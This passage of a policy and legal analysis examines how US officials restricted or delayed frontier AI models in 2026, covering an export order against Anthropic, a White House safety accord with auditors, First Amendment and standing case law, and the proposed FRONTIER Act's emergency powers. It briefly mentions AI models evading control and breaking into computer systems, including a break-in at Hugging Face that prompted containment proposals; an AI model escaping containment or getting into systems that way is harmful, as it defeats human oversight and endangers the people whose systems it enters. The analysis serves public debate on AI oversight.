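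But Lin could examine a written memorandum and the defence secretary's public posts. A judge would have much less to work with if all the evidence were in an unpublished letter. British judges have another way to deal with selective treatment. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court quashed an order that cut off Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, from London's financial markets, partly because the Treasury had not justified singling it out from other Iranian banks.

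Secrecy also weakens the case for judicial deference. Judges defer to security officials because they assume the officials have better information and have weighed it properly. If officials give no reasons, neither the company nor the court can check that assumption. The government can fairly reply that publishing a method for bypassing a model's safeguards would teach it to attackers. That justifies keeping the method secret, but not withholding the legal basis for an order or the standard a model must meet.

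The promise that officials can correct a mistake later is the weakest part of the argument. Legion LegalTech could not get back the days its product was down. R Street also warns that an export order used this way becomes "a standing policy tool" for every later administration, and that foreign customers will turn to other suppliers. An expiry date would limit later administrations' use of the order, but an "is informed" letter is not required to have one.

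An old power may also be too blunt for the danger. R Street points out that an American could lawfully have asked Fable a question and passed the answer to a foreigner, while a foreigner could have hidden their location with a virtual private network. R Street goes too far, however, in calling it impossible to comply with a restriction based on nationality. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship.

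A blunt order may still be justified, despite its drawbacks, if the alternative is mass death. Justifying one depends on good evidence about the model, and the June evidence was mostly about minor software flaws.

### Where the critics disagree

Days before the government used export law against Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it to have more power over frontier models. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

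Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework for the June order was plausible but the facts were uncertain. He also thinks that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process.

R Street is more hostile to the order, which it regards as a licensing regime with less process than the voluntary regime it replaced. It fears that regulation at the whim of politicians will cause American companies to lose their lead.

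In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the left-leaning Center for American Progress accepts that the June order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have issued it. It objects to one president deciding in secret which models may launch. It imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule an order.

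The four agree more than the argument over Anthropic suggests. Three would accept some power to block a dangerous model, and all four object to decisions made without clear rules. Their criticisms apply less strongly to a short-term order, with published reasons, against a danger that officials can document, and much more strongly to the use of an old statute as a permanent licensing system.

### Requests with a statute behind them

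Officials can also get a developer to delay a model without ordering it to. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export letter, President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. According to HSF Kramer, it set up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before release. R Street reports that Trump had dropped a planned 90-day window after industry leaders objected. The order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement.

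The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes a White House meeting that week with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. Companies that were not at the meeting could not look up which models the framework covered or what the reviewers were testing for.

OpenAI had already shown how such a system could work. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, and said it had told the government who they were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly. Officials had delayed a frontier model's general release for about 12 days without citing a statute.

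The White House accord of 29 September is more formal but no more binding. Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding". It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

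The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the president's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

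The controls are supposed to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That would address break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines before anyone outside it had reached a conclusion about its models.

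### Why companies comply, and whether they could sue

The government has given developers several reasons to agree to its requests. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose its controls on Anthropic, and could send a similar letter to anyone else. OpenAI had a classified Pentagon contract to protect. Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum that labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, is a vice chair of the task force that met the companies in December. HSF Kramer advises businesses that working with regulators may bring faster and better results than suing them.

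The Center for American Progress infers pressure from the timing, since OpenAI agreed to the request while Fable was still offline. That inference is reasonable, but the evidence does not prove that OpenAI gave in to a threat. OpenAI described the request as part of its ongoing engagement with the government and has not said that it feared an export order. A developer may also welcome help with testing.

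American courts can sometimes review informal pressure from officials. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The commission could not ban books, but distributors understood the threat. In 2024 the Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association pursue its claim that a New York regulator had coerced insurers into dropping the group because of its views. A developer could use these cases if officials threatened it with an export letter, but it would have to show that the officials were suppressing speech.

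A customer would have more trouble suing. In another 2024 case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Court dismissed the case because the users could not show that the government, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to cause them future harm. A business that waited 12 days for GPT-5.6 would face the same difficulty, especially as the delay is over. The developer is in the best position to sue, but it also has the most to lose by annoying the government.

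The accord would be even harder to challenge, because nobody has ordered the companies to do anything. The government would also struggle to enforce it directly, though it might be able to use consumer protection law against a company that falsely told the public that it was following the accord. Companies in the EU would also find it hard to challenge a request, because EU courts can annul only acts that have legal effects, and a request has none.

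### What the FRONTIER Act would change

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would replace much of this improvised use of old statutes with reporting duties and a specific emergency power. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control. Officials would therefore not need to identify a foreign party, a border crossing or an infectious disease.

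| Point | June export order | White House accord | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, or an essential emerging technology | None; the companies agreed | For an emergency order, a present or impending catastrophic risk |
| Duties | Get a licence before giving foreigners access | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | Publish safety information, report incidents, undergo audits and obey emergency orders |
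| Review | Very limited | None stated | Departmental hearing first; court review after a final order |
| Status | Withdrawn on 30 June; Commerce may reimpose it | In force, with deadlines in December and January | Not yet law |

The duties grow with the size of the developer. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model would have to publish a report on it at release and report critical safety incidents. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, and report catastrophic risks from models they use only in-house. The largest developers would have to give a licensed outside verifier continuous access, and the verifier would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce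 Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk.

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, this bill would let officials act before an incident and against a model available only inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, though the secretary could renew it on fresh findings. Each order would have to state the conditions for ending it. An order would cover modified versions of the model but would not bind third parties who had already downloaded the weights.

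The bill would make this emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would end much of the stretching of older statutes, but officials could try to avoid the clause by citing a different reason. If Commerce cited Russian intelligence rather than catastrophe, it could argue that the June order was still available. A court would have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive.

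Court review is the bill's weakest point. A developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, and the secretary would have 30 days to decide. Courts could not hear an ordinary challenge until there was a final order. An 18-day order like the one in June could therefore end without a judge considering whether the facts supported it.

The bill preserves constitutional claims against the emergency power itself or the secretary's authority. It is less clear whether a developer could immediately challenge a particular order as punishment for its opinions. If courts decide that AI models are speech, a delay in hearing that claim could also violate the rule that a licensing scheme must offer prompt court review. Congress could reduce this risk by letting a judge examine a provisional order within days while the order stays in force.

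The bill would also bar states from imposing their own new duties on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and it targets laws in California, New York and Illinois. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. It would be bad for safety if the new federal office were slow or short of staff, because the states could not fill the gap.

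The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee session in September and new language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The House does not appear to have voted on the bill since.
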